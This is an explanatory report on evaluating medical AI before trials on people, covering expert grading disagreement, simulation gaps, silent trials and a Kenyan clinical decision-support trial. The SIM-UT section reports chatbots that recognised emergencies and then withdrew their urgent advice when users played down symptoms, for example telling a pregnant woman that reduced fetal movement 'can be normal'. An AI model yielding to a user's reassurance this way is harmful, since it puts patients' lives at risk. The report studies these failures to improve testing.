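Some of this disagreement is avoidable. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was badly worded, but on only 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as for cases with no uncertainty. A nurse who reads the test cases beforehand could remove some of the disagreement by asking for missing information, such as a patient's blood pressure. But these differences between cases explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreement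 would remain even with better cases.

Other disagreements are about values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists grade 360 AI answers to invented mental health messages, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Reliability for the eight qualities they graded ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers involving hallucinations and suicide, where a mistake could be fatal, and least about ADHD.

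Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists had understood the instructions but wanted different things from the answers. The first mainly asked whether an answer could hurt someone, the second whether it would keep the person engaged and seeking help, and the third whether it suited the person's culture. The third also wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of answers a 2 out of 5 for respecting its limits. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4 on that question, the third nearly always gave a 2.

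Three psychiatrists are a very small sample, and the pattern differs from HealthBench, where consistent differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Much of the difference may come from the task, since HealthBench physicians gave yes-or-no answers on specific criteria while the psychiatrists rated broad qualities such as empathy. A team that wants consistent grades should ask specific questions, but it can't write specific questions about caution with a suicidal person without first deciding how cautious the AI should be.

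### Recording disagreement

Averaging experts' grades, the usual remedy when they disagree, can hide a failing grade. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), Afrasyab asked two independent clinicians whether AI systems had responded appropriately to messages with information removed. One accepted 52% of the answers and the other accepted 70% of the same set. If the pass mark were 60%, a system with these grades would pass on its average of 61%, even though the first clinician would clearly have failed it.

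Jafari and colleagues describe averaging experts' grades as a policy choice, because it determines which errors a system makes and who bears the risk. They recommend that experts state their clinical approach before grading, and that researchers keep each expert's grades and report how much the experts agree on each quality. Cases on which experts disagree should be handled more cautiously in use or referred to a person.

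Even when experts disagree, a test needs a scoring rule to determine whether the system passed. The team can choose one in advance, for example by counting a case as an emergency if any of three nurses says it is, and then also publish the result under each nurse's standard. The disagreement matters little if the system passes under all of them, but if it passes under only one, the reviewers need to know that before people take part.

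Handing the grading to a language model doesn't avoid the problem. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a model agreed with physicians slightly more often than they agreed with one another, but a model can match a divided group fairly well and still favor one side. The four model graders in Afrasyab's study accepted between 66% and 84% of the answers, so all were more lenient than the stricter clinician. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) adds that comparing a model with the experts' average makes the model look better than it is, because averaging smooths out each expert's quirks.

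### Who counts as an expert

Professionals can also agree and still be wrong, especially about their own habits, and they may not know what happens to people after an appointment.

The case for including claimants, patients and front-line staff is that they often have relevant knowledge. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023) describes a study of software that a US county used to decide who should get housing first. The researchers used comic strips to explain its design to four county workers, five non-profit staff and twelve people who were or had been homeless. Some participants noticed that the software predicted events such as psychiatric hospital stays, which are expensive for public institutions. One service provider said it seemed to measure "financial cost to systems that have power" more than harm to people.

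This is close to the flaw in the health score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, and the participants spotted it without training in statistics. Interviews can't show how much damage the choice did, and the same provider accepted that there might be no better measures. But the question was a good one, and the county no longer invited such questions. Service providers could discuss an older questionnaire about once a year until the county switched to software. County workers said many colleagues doubted that people without AI expertise could say anything useful about it.

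There are reasonable objections to giving affected people this role. They have a stake in the outcome, although so do the agency and the software company. A handful of volunteers can't speak for everyone, and outreach workers helped find the volunteers in this study, so people who avoid services may have been missing. Some may reject the whole idea, like the participants who said that everyone has a right to housing and nobody should be ranked for it. In fraud detection, people who learn exactly how the software works could use that knowledge to evade detection.

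These objections are strongest against letting affected people decide everything, and much weaker against asking them about the target, which errors are worst and how a wrong decision affects a household. Claimants can answer those questions without seeing the software's exact rules. Statisticians should still check whether its predictions are accurate. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, propose a rotating panel of affected people and specialists from several fields. Amsterdam has consulted a council of benefits claimants about a fraud model. Jafari and colleagues expect wider participation to produce more disagreement, which is another reason to record disagreements properly.

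### Advising, approving and supervising

An adviser suggests changes, which the team can ignore. An approver can refuse to let the test start, and a supervisor watches the test and can stop it. Commenting on a product's answers is a different job from deciding whether the product is ready, though advice is easy to mistake for approval. Advisory Board (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT Health and gave feedback on its outputs over 600,000 times. Their work may well have made it safer, but ChatGPT Health still underestimated the urgency of many emergencies in the independent test by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

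Advice is most useful early, while the target is still easy to change. In *Growing Demand for Ethics Expertise to Evaluate AI Tools* (2025), Kusterbeck quotes the ethicist Michael Zimmer, who wants ethicists to be active collaborators in design, and the same argument applies to nurses and caseworkers. But someone who has spent a year helping to design a system will find it hard to judge it impartially, so someone else should approve the test.

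Supervisors need enough time to watch and the authority to act immediately, as the physicians in the AMIE study had. A nurse has neither if they must supervise a pilot on top of a full shift and call a manager before switching anything off.

Conflicts of interest affect all three jobs. An expert may take money from the software's maker, run a department that wants shorter queues, or fear that the software will replace them. The Common Rule bars IRB members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest, except to supply information the board requests. This is a good model for other settings, because in a small field the person who knows most about a system may have helped build it. German works councils, which represent employees, can call in their own expert to assess AI, so they needn't rely on the employer's.

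When a conflict of interest is unavoidable, a team can limit its effect. Afrasyab, a physician who could not recruit a third outside clinician, served as the third grader. The study disclosed this and reported the two independent clinicians' results separately, and the graders did not know which model had written each answer. Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the health software's maker until they had finished their analysis. They then began working with it, unpaid, on a better prediction target.

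## What can simulation results show before a test on people?

Once a team has decided what the system should predict and how to score it, the team can test the system in simulation, where mistakes hurt nobody. "Simulation" can mean at least five kinds of test, and each leaves out something different.

| Kind | What the team does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed records | Runs the system on old cases | What staff or patients would have done with the output |
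| Written cases | Gives the system descriptions that experts wrote | The person's own struggle to explain the problem |
| Simulated users | Has a language model play the patient, claimant or customer | Much of the confusion, impatience and fear of real people |
| Synthetic data | Runs the system on artificial records that imitate real ones | Patterns that the generator missed, often in small groups |
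| Workflow models | Puts the system into a computer model of staff, queues and beds | Any behaviour the modellers didn't think to include |

Replayed records come closest to real cases, but they contain only the results of decisions people actually made. If a benefits agency never checked a claim, nobody can tell from its records whether the claim was honest.

A written case usually leaves out a lot of work, because someone has already questioned the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between what patients say and a case description that a model can use. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. For 66 of the 80 new outpatients in a classic study, the referral letter and the doctor's questions were enough to reach the diagnosis that doctors finally accepted. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026)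 similarly objects that, in a test where a model outscored physicians, clinicians had first selected and "cleaned up" the cases.

A workflow model can show whether staff have time to act on a tool's advice. Suppose a triage tool correctly flags 15 urgent patients an hour, but staff can see only 12. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 24 urgent patients are waiting, even though the tool made no mistakes. Dorosan, Chen and colleagues argue in *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) that accuracy measures miss such effects on patients, staff and costs. By April 2024, they had found only 21 hospital studies modelling the workflow that met the criteria for their planned review.

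### The Oxford trial

The simulation gap is the difference between a system's results in simulation and its results with real people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap for medical advice in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The team randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally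 use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The team collected 600 responses from each of the four groups.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time, Llama 3 99.2% and Command R+ 90.8%. They chose the right course of action much less often, at 64.7%, 48.8% and 55.5% respectively. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient and asked one of the three models for advice. They ran each scenario ten times with each model, for 300 simulated conversations in total.

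| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People without the models | Better than people using them | About the same as people using them |

People who used the models did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

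Information was lost in both directions between users and models. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that left out important facts, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, well below their scores when given the full scenario. Users then failed to pick out the relevant conditions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were hardly more accurate. Some advice was also inconsistent. Two users described a likely brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was rightly sent to emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

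On average, the simulated patients did better than real people by at least 26 percentage points at identifying conditions and 13 at choosing the course of action. Their answers were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

A simulation with inflated scores would still be useful if it showed which scenarios were hardest for people. Bean and colleagues checked this by fitting a line to the scores. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+, which shows a weak relationship. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which shows no relationship. Each slope comes from only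 ten scenarios and has a margin of error between 0.25 and 0.51, so a moderate relationship is still possible in some cases. Exam questions were no better a guide, since in several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions while its users scored below 20%.

The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might try harder to explain it, or be too frightened to explain it well. The models also date from 2024, and today's are far more capable. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models and human participants. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but don't know whether people using them will do better too.

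AMIE's accuracy with real patients gives some reason for optimism, because AMIE asks about symptoms instead of waiting for patients to mention them. But the AMIE team measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not of what patients concluded from it. The Oxford participants often drew the wrong conclusions from conversations that contained a right answer.

### Why simulated users are often too easy

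Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, they had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and then had 31 language models play the same customers. The same AI agent served both groups, and completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

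Zhou and colleagues call testing an agent on simulated customers an "easy mode". Simulated customers tend to open with their full name, email address and order number, while a real one may just ask for help with a return. People wrote very short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o playing the customer, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Real customers also lost patience and blamed the agent. An agent that deals only with simulated customers gets little practice at asking for missing facts or calming people down.

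A better language model doesn't necessarily simulate people more accurately. The researchers scored how closely each simulator resembled the human customers, from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Telling one model how real customers behave made some of its behavior more realistic but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

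Simulated users don't always make things easier, though. Four models that developers had specially trained to imitate people gave the agent lower success rates than real customers did, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real chatbot conversations and had simulators write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time when the chatbot had challenged their view, and 8.2% when it had agreed with them. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both situations. Two Claude-based simulators responded to disagreement much as people do, but pushed back far too often, up to 50% of the time after a challenge. (Language models did the labelling in this study, without human checks.)

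A team therefore can't assume its simulated patients are too cooperative or too difficult until it compares them with its own users. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their customer service results may not carry over to clinics, and their human customers were also playing a role. The researchers recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the main conclusions hold.

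### Making simulated patients harder

Developers can make simulated patients more difficult. In *VeriSim*, Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) gave them poor memories, limited medical vocabulary, anxiety or a reluctance to mention alcohol. A second program checked each answer against the patient's record, so that a confused patient could be vague about a symptom but not invent one. Across seven models, diagnostic accuracy fell by 15 to 25 percentage points.

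Simulation can also show which patients a tool is likely to serve poorly. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) ran 500 simulated conversations with a tool that helps choose antidepressants. The tool's first guess at the medical term for a patient's description was right 81.9% of the time for simulated patients with good health literacy, but only 47.6% of the time for those with limited health literacy. Its recommendations were also worse for the second group. Neither study compared these results with real patients, so the exact figures may be off, but a gap this large is a good reason to include people with limited health literacy in any later test.

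*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026), the most practical example, tested three health chatbots on WhatsApp. One supports people who look after children with hearing problems in South Africa, one coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, and one screens people in India for a breathing exercise programme. Two of the six authors work for UserTrace, which makes the testing tool. The other four work for the chatbots' operators or for the company whose platform hosts the chatbots. All six therefore had an interest in showing that the method works and that the repaired chatbots are safer.

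In more than 5,000 turns of conversation, the researchers found a dangerous pattern in which chatbots recognised an emergency and gave the right advice, then withdrew it when the user played down the symptoms without adding any new medical facts. A simulated woman who was 32 weeks pregnant said her baby was moving less. When she added that babies sleep a lot, one chatbot replied that a couple of small movements "can be normal". Another chatbot told the parent of a child with suspected meningitis that the infection might be clearing up. Versions built on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma all had the problem.

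Local teams who worked with the chatbots' users helped make the cases realistic. They compared the simulated users' phrasing and constraints with samples of real conversations, and asked for changes over several rounds until they found the results representative. Some simulated users in India mixed Hindi with English, or knew their pills only by colour and shape. One in Kenya couldn't afford the brown rice and oats that the chatbot recommended. The researchers also had to tell the simulated users to resist advice, because language models are too agreeable by default.

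The local experts also defined what counted as safe. In India, two physiotherapists decided beforehand whether each of 43 cases should join the programme, stay out or see a clinician. In Kenya and South Africa, a single clinician set the correct level of urgency, which is a weaker standard than using two experts. When one Kenyan chatbot sent a case of vaginal bleeding to a clinician instead of treating it as an emergency, the evaluators rated this one level too low, while the clinical lead called it a miss.

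Some of the faults were outside the language models. In the Kenyan system, a user's "thanks" could end the session while a safety concern was still open. In another case, the software sent a user back to the main menu after flagging her for review by a clinician, so her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, reached neither the chatbot nor a person. Testing the model alone would not have found either problem.

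In Kenya, the chatbots at first maintained their emergency advice in only two of nine cases in which users played down their symptoms. After changes to the instructions and surrounding software, they did so in all nine. The meningitis case in South Africa improved less. The repaired chatbot refused seven times to say that the child could wait until morning, but it never recommended anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

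The evidence of failures is convincing despite the commercial interest, because readers can see from the quoted conversations that the advice was dangerous. The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker. The researchers who found and fixed the faults also did the retesting, with the same kind of simulated users. The same model played the users and graded the chatbots. The researchers say that live monitoring is still necessary.

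### How much a failure or a pass is worth

A single dangerous answer to a realistic question proves that a system can give dangerous answers, which is usually a reason to investigate or repair it. Good answers to simulated patients are only weak evidence of safety, because no number of them proves that the system will advise real patients well.

How weak depends on the simulation. Suppose 30 of 100 systems are dangerous, and developers test all of them in simulation.

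| Dangerous systems that fail | Safe systems that fail | Chance that a failed system is dangerous | Chance that a passed system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |
| 60% | 50% | 34% | 26% |
| 95% | 10% | 80% | 2% |

In the first row, failing raises the chance of danger from 30% to 72%, while passing only halves it. In the second row, unrealistic cases make half the safe systems fail, so a failure is very weak evidence of danger. In the third row, a pass is strong evidence of safety. The asymmetry therefore doesn't always hold, but a team can claim that the third row applies only if it has compared its simulation with what happens to people. Such comparisons need human trials, and WHO cites a count of only 65 published randomised trials of medical AI between 2020 and 2022.

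Simulation results can be close to results from people. Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewPlayground*, built a simulation for testing AI systems that conduct research interviews. They tested five such interviewers on three topics with 450 people and with simulated participants. The average correlation between the two sets of results was 0.86 across 12 measures, such as how many leading questions the interviewer asked. The correlation was lower for how comfortable people felt (0.60) and how they rated the experience (0.67). When simulated participants didn't want to discuss something, they said so, whereas real ones often kept quiet and complained in a survey afterwards.

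Two of the six authors work for Listen Labs, the company that recruited the participants. The researchers also used the human participants' survey answers to set the mix of personalities in the simulation, so its predictions relied partly on data from the people it was predicting. Still, the result is much better than the Oxford trial's. One likely reason is that most of the 12 measures describe the conversation itself, while the Oxford team measured what people decided afterwards. For a triage chatbot, a simulation may predict quite well whether the chatbot asks about chest pain, but poorly whether the patient then goes to hospital.

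### False failures

A simulation can also make a good system look dangerous. This may partly explain why Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health underestimated 52% of emergencies. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that, in the same test, the chatbot recommended too high a level of care for 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the test was more like an exam than a conversation, because the chatbot had to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. They gave five other models an asthma emergency 25 times each, with and without the choice of letters. GPT-5.2 picked the right letter 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never, but all three recommended emergency care every time when they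 could answer in their own words. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

This shows that the format can produce failures, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the researchers couldn't test it in their region. They also used language models to write their 17 cases and to grade the free-text answers. Overall accuracy rose only modestly, from 63.6% in the exam format to 70.1% with more natural messages. On some of Ramaswamy's original prompts, GPT-5.2 recognised every emergency, while Claude Opus missed about half. Removing the exam instructions made some models better and others worse. The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the product fails in ordinary use, and the true rate could be lower or higher.

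Faults in the test software can also mislead. In the first three rounds of the Kenyan test, the chatbot carried over details from one simulated user to the next, and addressed a farmer as a new mother. Mittal and colleagues warn against taking the scores from those rounds at face value. Automatic scoring can be wrong too. In the customer service study, the human customers rated 70.6% of the conversations that the software had marked as failures as successful.

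After a failure in simulation, someone should read the conversation before the team changes the system. A nurse can judge whether a real patient might write such a message and whether the answer would have put that patient at risk. If the answer was unsafe only because of an artificial format, the team can rerun the case in a natural one.

It makes sense to take failures seriously even when some turn out to be mistakes, because investigating a false failure usually takes only a few days, while a false pass can lead to a death. But repairing a fault that doesn't exist can also do harm, for example by making a chatbot send too many people to hospital. The successful repairs that Mittal and colleagues describe in detail all involve users who needed urgent care. A fair test would also include users who supply a genuinely reassuring fact, to see whether the chatbot can still change its advice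 when it should.

### Does simulation itself need ethics review?

Tests on entirely invented cases affect nobody, and sending them all to a research ethics committee would take up time the committee needs for pilots. But simulations often involve people. The Oxford team needed approval from an ethics committee because it recruited human participants, and so did Ivey and colleagues. Local experts checked the WhatsApp simulations against real users' health conversations, which are sensitive even if nobody contacts the users again. A simulated emergency on a live service could also take up a real clinician's time, so it's safer to run such tests on a separate copy of the service.

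Synthetic data are harder to classify. In the definition WHO uses, an AI model trains on real records and then generates artificial ones with the same overall properties. This can protect privacy and add cases from groups with few records. But WHO warns that someone could still identify the people behind the data, especially if the dataset mixes real and artificial records or contains voices or video. It also warns that organisations could use a synthetic version to share data they couldn't lawfully or ethically share in the original form. WHO says researchers should use synthetic data to strengthen privacy and never to escape oversight.

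Synthetic data can also mislead. WHO describes "intersectional hallucinations", which are links between characteristics such as age, race and gender that don't exist in the real records. Developers can reduce them but not remove them, because synthetic records that reproduced every real link would copy the originals and protect nobody's privacy. If a generator loses a real link, a model may underestimate the risk to vulnerable patients. For example, if heart attacks in young women are rare in the original records, the generator might give these women the symptoms of older men. A triage tool could then pass every test on the synthetic data and still miss young women's heart attacks in the clinic.

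More synthetic records won't fix this if the original data contain too few people from the group. WHO suggests working with underrepresented communities to collect more real data, and worries that synthetic data will give researchers a reason to have less contact with them. Experts disagree about whether people must consent before someone uses their records to generate synthetic ones, and the law differs between countries.

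A sensible rule would require advance review of simulations that use identifiable records, real conversations or human participants, and let teams run invented cases without it. When a team later asks to start a pilot, it should tell the committee where the simulated cases came from, who checked them, which groups they left out and whether anyone has compared the results with those from real people. WHO wants researchers to disclose the origin, biases and privacy risks of synthetic data, and a committee that approves a pilot based on such data needs this information as much as the score.

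## What should come before a test of AI in medical triage?

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, so that staff see the sickest first. Undertriage is rating someone as less urgent than they are, which delays their treatment. Overtriage is rating someone as more urgent than they are, which makes crowding worse, according to Wong and Wong (2026) in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*. Software could avoid all undertriage by rating every patient as an emergency, so a test plan should set limits on both errors.

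Some of the best evidence on how to prepare a test of AI triage comes from primary care in Kenya, where researchers followed one AI tool from its first use to a randomised trial. The tool checked clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans rather than prioritising patients, but a hospital planning a triage pilot faces most of the same problems.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, triage software rates each patient's urgency on arrival, using only what the nurse has entered by then. The nurse also rates the patient's urgency, without seeing the software's rating. Later, experts who have seen neither rating use the full record to decide how urgent the case was, and the team compares the results.

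The tool for predicting kidney blockages in infants that Joshi and colleagues mention shows what this can reveal. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a children's hospital in Toronto tested the tool, which used ultrasound images to predict which swollen kidneys would need surgery. On old images that the developers had held back, its AUROC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients' scans while doctors treated the patients as usual. The AUROC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance, and the software marked every kidney as blocked.

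The new patients were younger, and more of their blockages were on the right side, so the team first adjusted for age and side. That raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main problem was the file format, because the developers had trained the software on JPEG images and the new ones were PNGs. Converting them raised the AUROC to 0.85. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUROC was 0.91, although only 28 of those patients had a blocked kidney. Triage software could fail for a similar reason, such as a hospital recording a missing blood pressure as zero.

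Checking the software's answers is hard because the record used to check them can depend on the care patients received. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as blocked if surgeons operated on it, so their standard depended on the surgeons' decisions. In triage, good care can hide how urgent a case was. If a nurse rates someone as an emergency and doctors treat them at once, the patient may recover so well that the record looks like a mild case, and software that rated it as routine will seem to have been right. The experts therefore have to judge how urgent the patient was on arrival, not just how things turned out. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026), paediatric specialists, nurses and two chatbots rated the same children, and the specialists' ratings were used as the standard.

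Few teams seem to check this thoroughly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026), published in *Nature Health*, found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met its criteria. Most reported technical measures such as the AUROC. Far fewer compared the software's output with the patients' actual clinical condition, and those that did varied widely in how much they checked. The articles also included relatively little about how staff would work with the software.

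In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Melissa McCradden, one of the reviewers, says she would like silent trials to become mandatory. She leads Project CANAIRI, which is writing guidance for these trials.

The Epic Sepsis Model, described earlier, is the best-known case of a tool being widely used before independent testing. It missed two thirds of patients with sepsis. Kwong and colleagues cite it as a warning because outside researchers found that it ranked patients poorly by risk and that its risk estimates didn't match how often sepsis occurred.

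Evidence from real use is still scarce. HealthDay (2026) reports that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues found that only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

### The Kenyan tool before its trial

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training instead of a medical degree, see most of the patients. In February 2024, Penda added a button to its electronic records that sent the clinician's notes, without the patient's name, to a large language model and returned advice. Its own quality team then checked 100 cases. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team found no unsafe advice.

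In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of outside physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024, when the tool was using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), including 37 cases of major concern. Penda's audit found no harmful advice in its 99 usable cases. If the panel's 7.8% rate had applied there, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups probably applied different standards. The difference is less striking for major concerns alone, because at the panel's rate a sample of 99 would contain none about 8% of the time. One physician also accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns.

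The panel's review came late. Clinicians had used the tool in 36,670 consultations in those three months alone. Penda advertised for the reviewers on January 30, 2025, the same day it started giving half its clinicians a second version. An independent review of a few hundred cases in early 2024 would have been cheap and could have influenced both versions.

The panel also found that harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 58% of cases, while clinicians acted on beneficial advice only 22% of the time. Part of what looks like severe automation bias may come from how the panel counted. In many of the major cases, the tool had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes, so the clinician could be counted as following the harmful advice without changing anything.

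The second version ran automatically whenever a clinician finished a section of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. It showed a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician had to acknowledge a red one before continuing. Penda's staff found several faults before launch. For example, acknowledging a red alert set off another check, which could produce a new alert about notes the clinician was still writing. Another fault appeared only in real use, when so many clinicians used the tool at once that its advice arrived too late.

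From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran in "shadow mode", logging alerts that nobody saw. At first, showing the alerts made hardly any difference, and 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the software more reliable, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The figure fell to 20% for clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% for the rest.

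A silent trial alone could not have predicted either result. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of clinical studies, also found a clear difference between tools built into clinicians' routine work and those that only issue passive alerts.

Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then rated the notes from 5,666 of nearly 40,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But the share of patients who said they weren't feeling better eight days later did not differ significantly (3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without). The physicians could judge only the notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes and not in the care. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

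A Kenyan research ethics committee at the charity Amref Health Africa approved the study. It decided that patients didn't need to give specific consent, because the research didn't change the care they would have received during Penda's rollout. The rollout did change their care, but Penda had decided on it as quality improvement. The study included only patients who had signed Penda's general consent form, which covers research use of their data.

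### When a hidden alert finds a patient in danger

One patient in the shadow-mode group was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The tool logged several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The clinician couldn't see them, and the patient died. Korom and colleagues report that correct use of the tool might have prevented the death. (An infant in the other group also died after red alerts recommended oxygen. Red alerts weren't reliably visible at that point, and it's unclear whether the clinician saw them.)

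A researcher who reads in a tool's hidden output that a patient is in danger has a duty to speak up, even if doing so compromises the data. In most silent trials, though, nobody reads the output until later, and it may be a poor guide to who is in danger. About 40% of the roughly 19,000 shadow-mode visits ended with a red alert, which is some 7,600 visits, or nearly 100 a day. The alert about the chest pain was harder to recognise as a warning on the day than it is now, because it was one of many and most of the others concerned patients who came to no serious harm. Acting on all of the alerts would have meant giving every clinician the tool.

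Still, a team that hid the ratings can't easily defend itself by saying nobody saw them. A reasonable compromise is to agree beforehand on a short list of life-threatening findings, such as very low oxygen or chest pain with a fast heartbeat. The software would send only those cases to a clinician outside the treating team, who would check the record within minutes and phone the clinic if the danger seemed real. The team would keep the original hidden rating, so the comparison would be little affected. This takes up a clinician's time and won't catch emergencies the software misses, but it would probably have flagged the patient with chest pain.

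If a hospital can't provide such cover, the team should at least tell the ethics committee, and also tell patients if it asks for their consent. Some teams ask for consent even when they hide the AI's output from the treating staff. In *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions*, for example, researchers did so and obtained written consent from every patient or a legal representative.

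The duty also grows as evidence accumulates. In a first silent trial, nobody knows whether the alerts are reliable. By January 2025, Penda's managers trusted the tool enough to give it to half their clinicians, so they needed a better reason to hide its alerts from the rest. Their reason was equipoise, meaning that nobody knew whether patients did better when clinicians saw the alerts.

### The randomised trial

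A randomised trial began in Penda's clinics on April 22, 2025, four days after the earlier study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who used the tool in the morning would still remember in the afternoon what they had learned from it.

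The same Amref committee approved the trial, but this time the researchers told patients that an AI tool would be assisting and got their written consent before they saw the clinician. A clinician could therefore use the tool without asking the patient in early April but not in late April, although the risk from the tool was much the same. The consent rules differed because the organisers classified the two projects differently. Requiring consent also meant that the trial had to exclude people who were too impaired to give it.

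Two county governments and Kenya's national science commission also authorised the trial. The country's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that the tool was outside its scope. The trial therefore needed no device approval of the kind the FDA can require, so safety depended more on the ethics committee and the trial's own safeguards.

Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The investigators had to report any death or other serious event to the ethics committees and an independent safety monitoring board within 48 hours of learning of it. The board held an early review after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. The investigators set no formal rule for stopping early if the tool proved effective, because the tool only advised clinicians.

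The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or specialist care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing which group a patient was in. Two judged each case separately, and a third decided if they disagreed.

| Outcome | With the tool | Without it | Odds with the tool compared with without, after adjustment |
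|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 patients | 17 patients | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

The brackets give the margin of error, and if the range includes 1, chance could explain the difference. The notes clearly improved. Treatment failure didn't fall significantly, and adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics even reversed the direction of the result. Any real effect is probably small, between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

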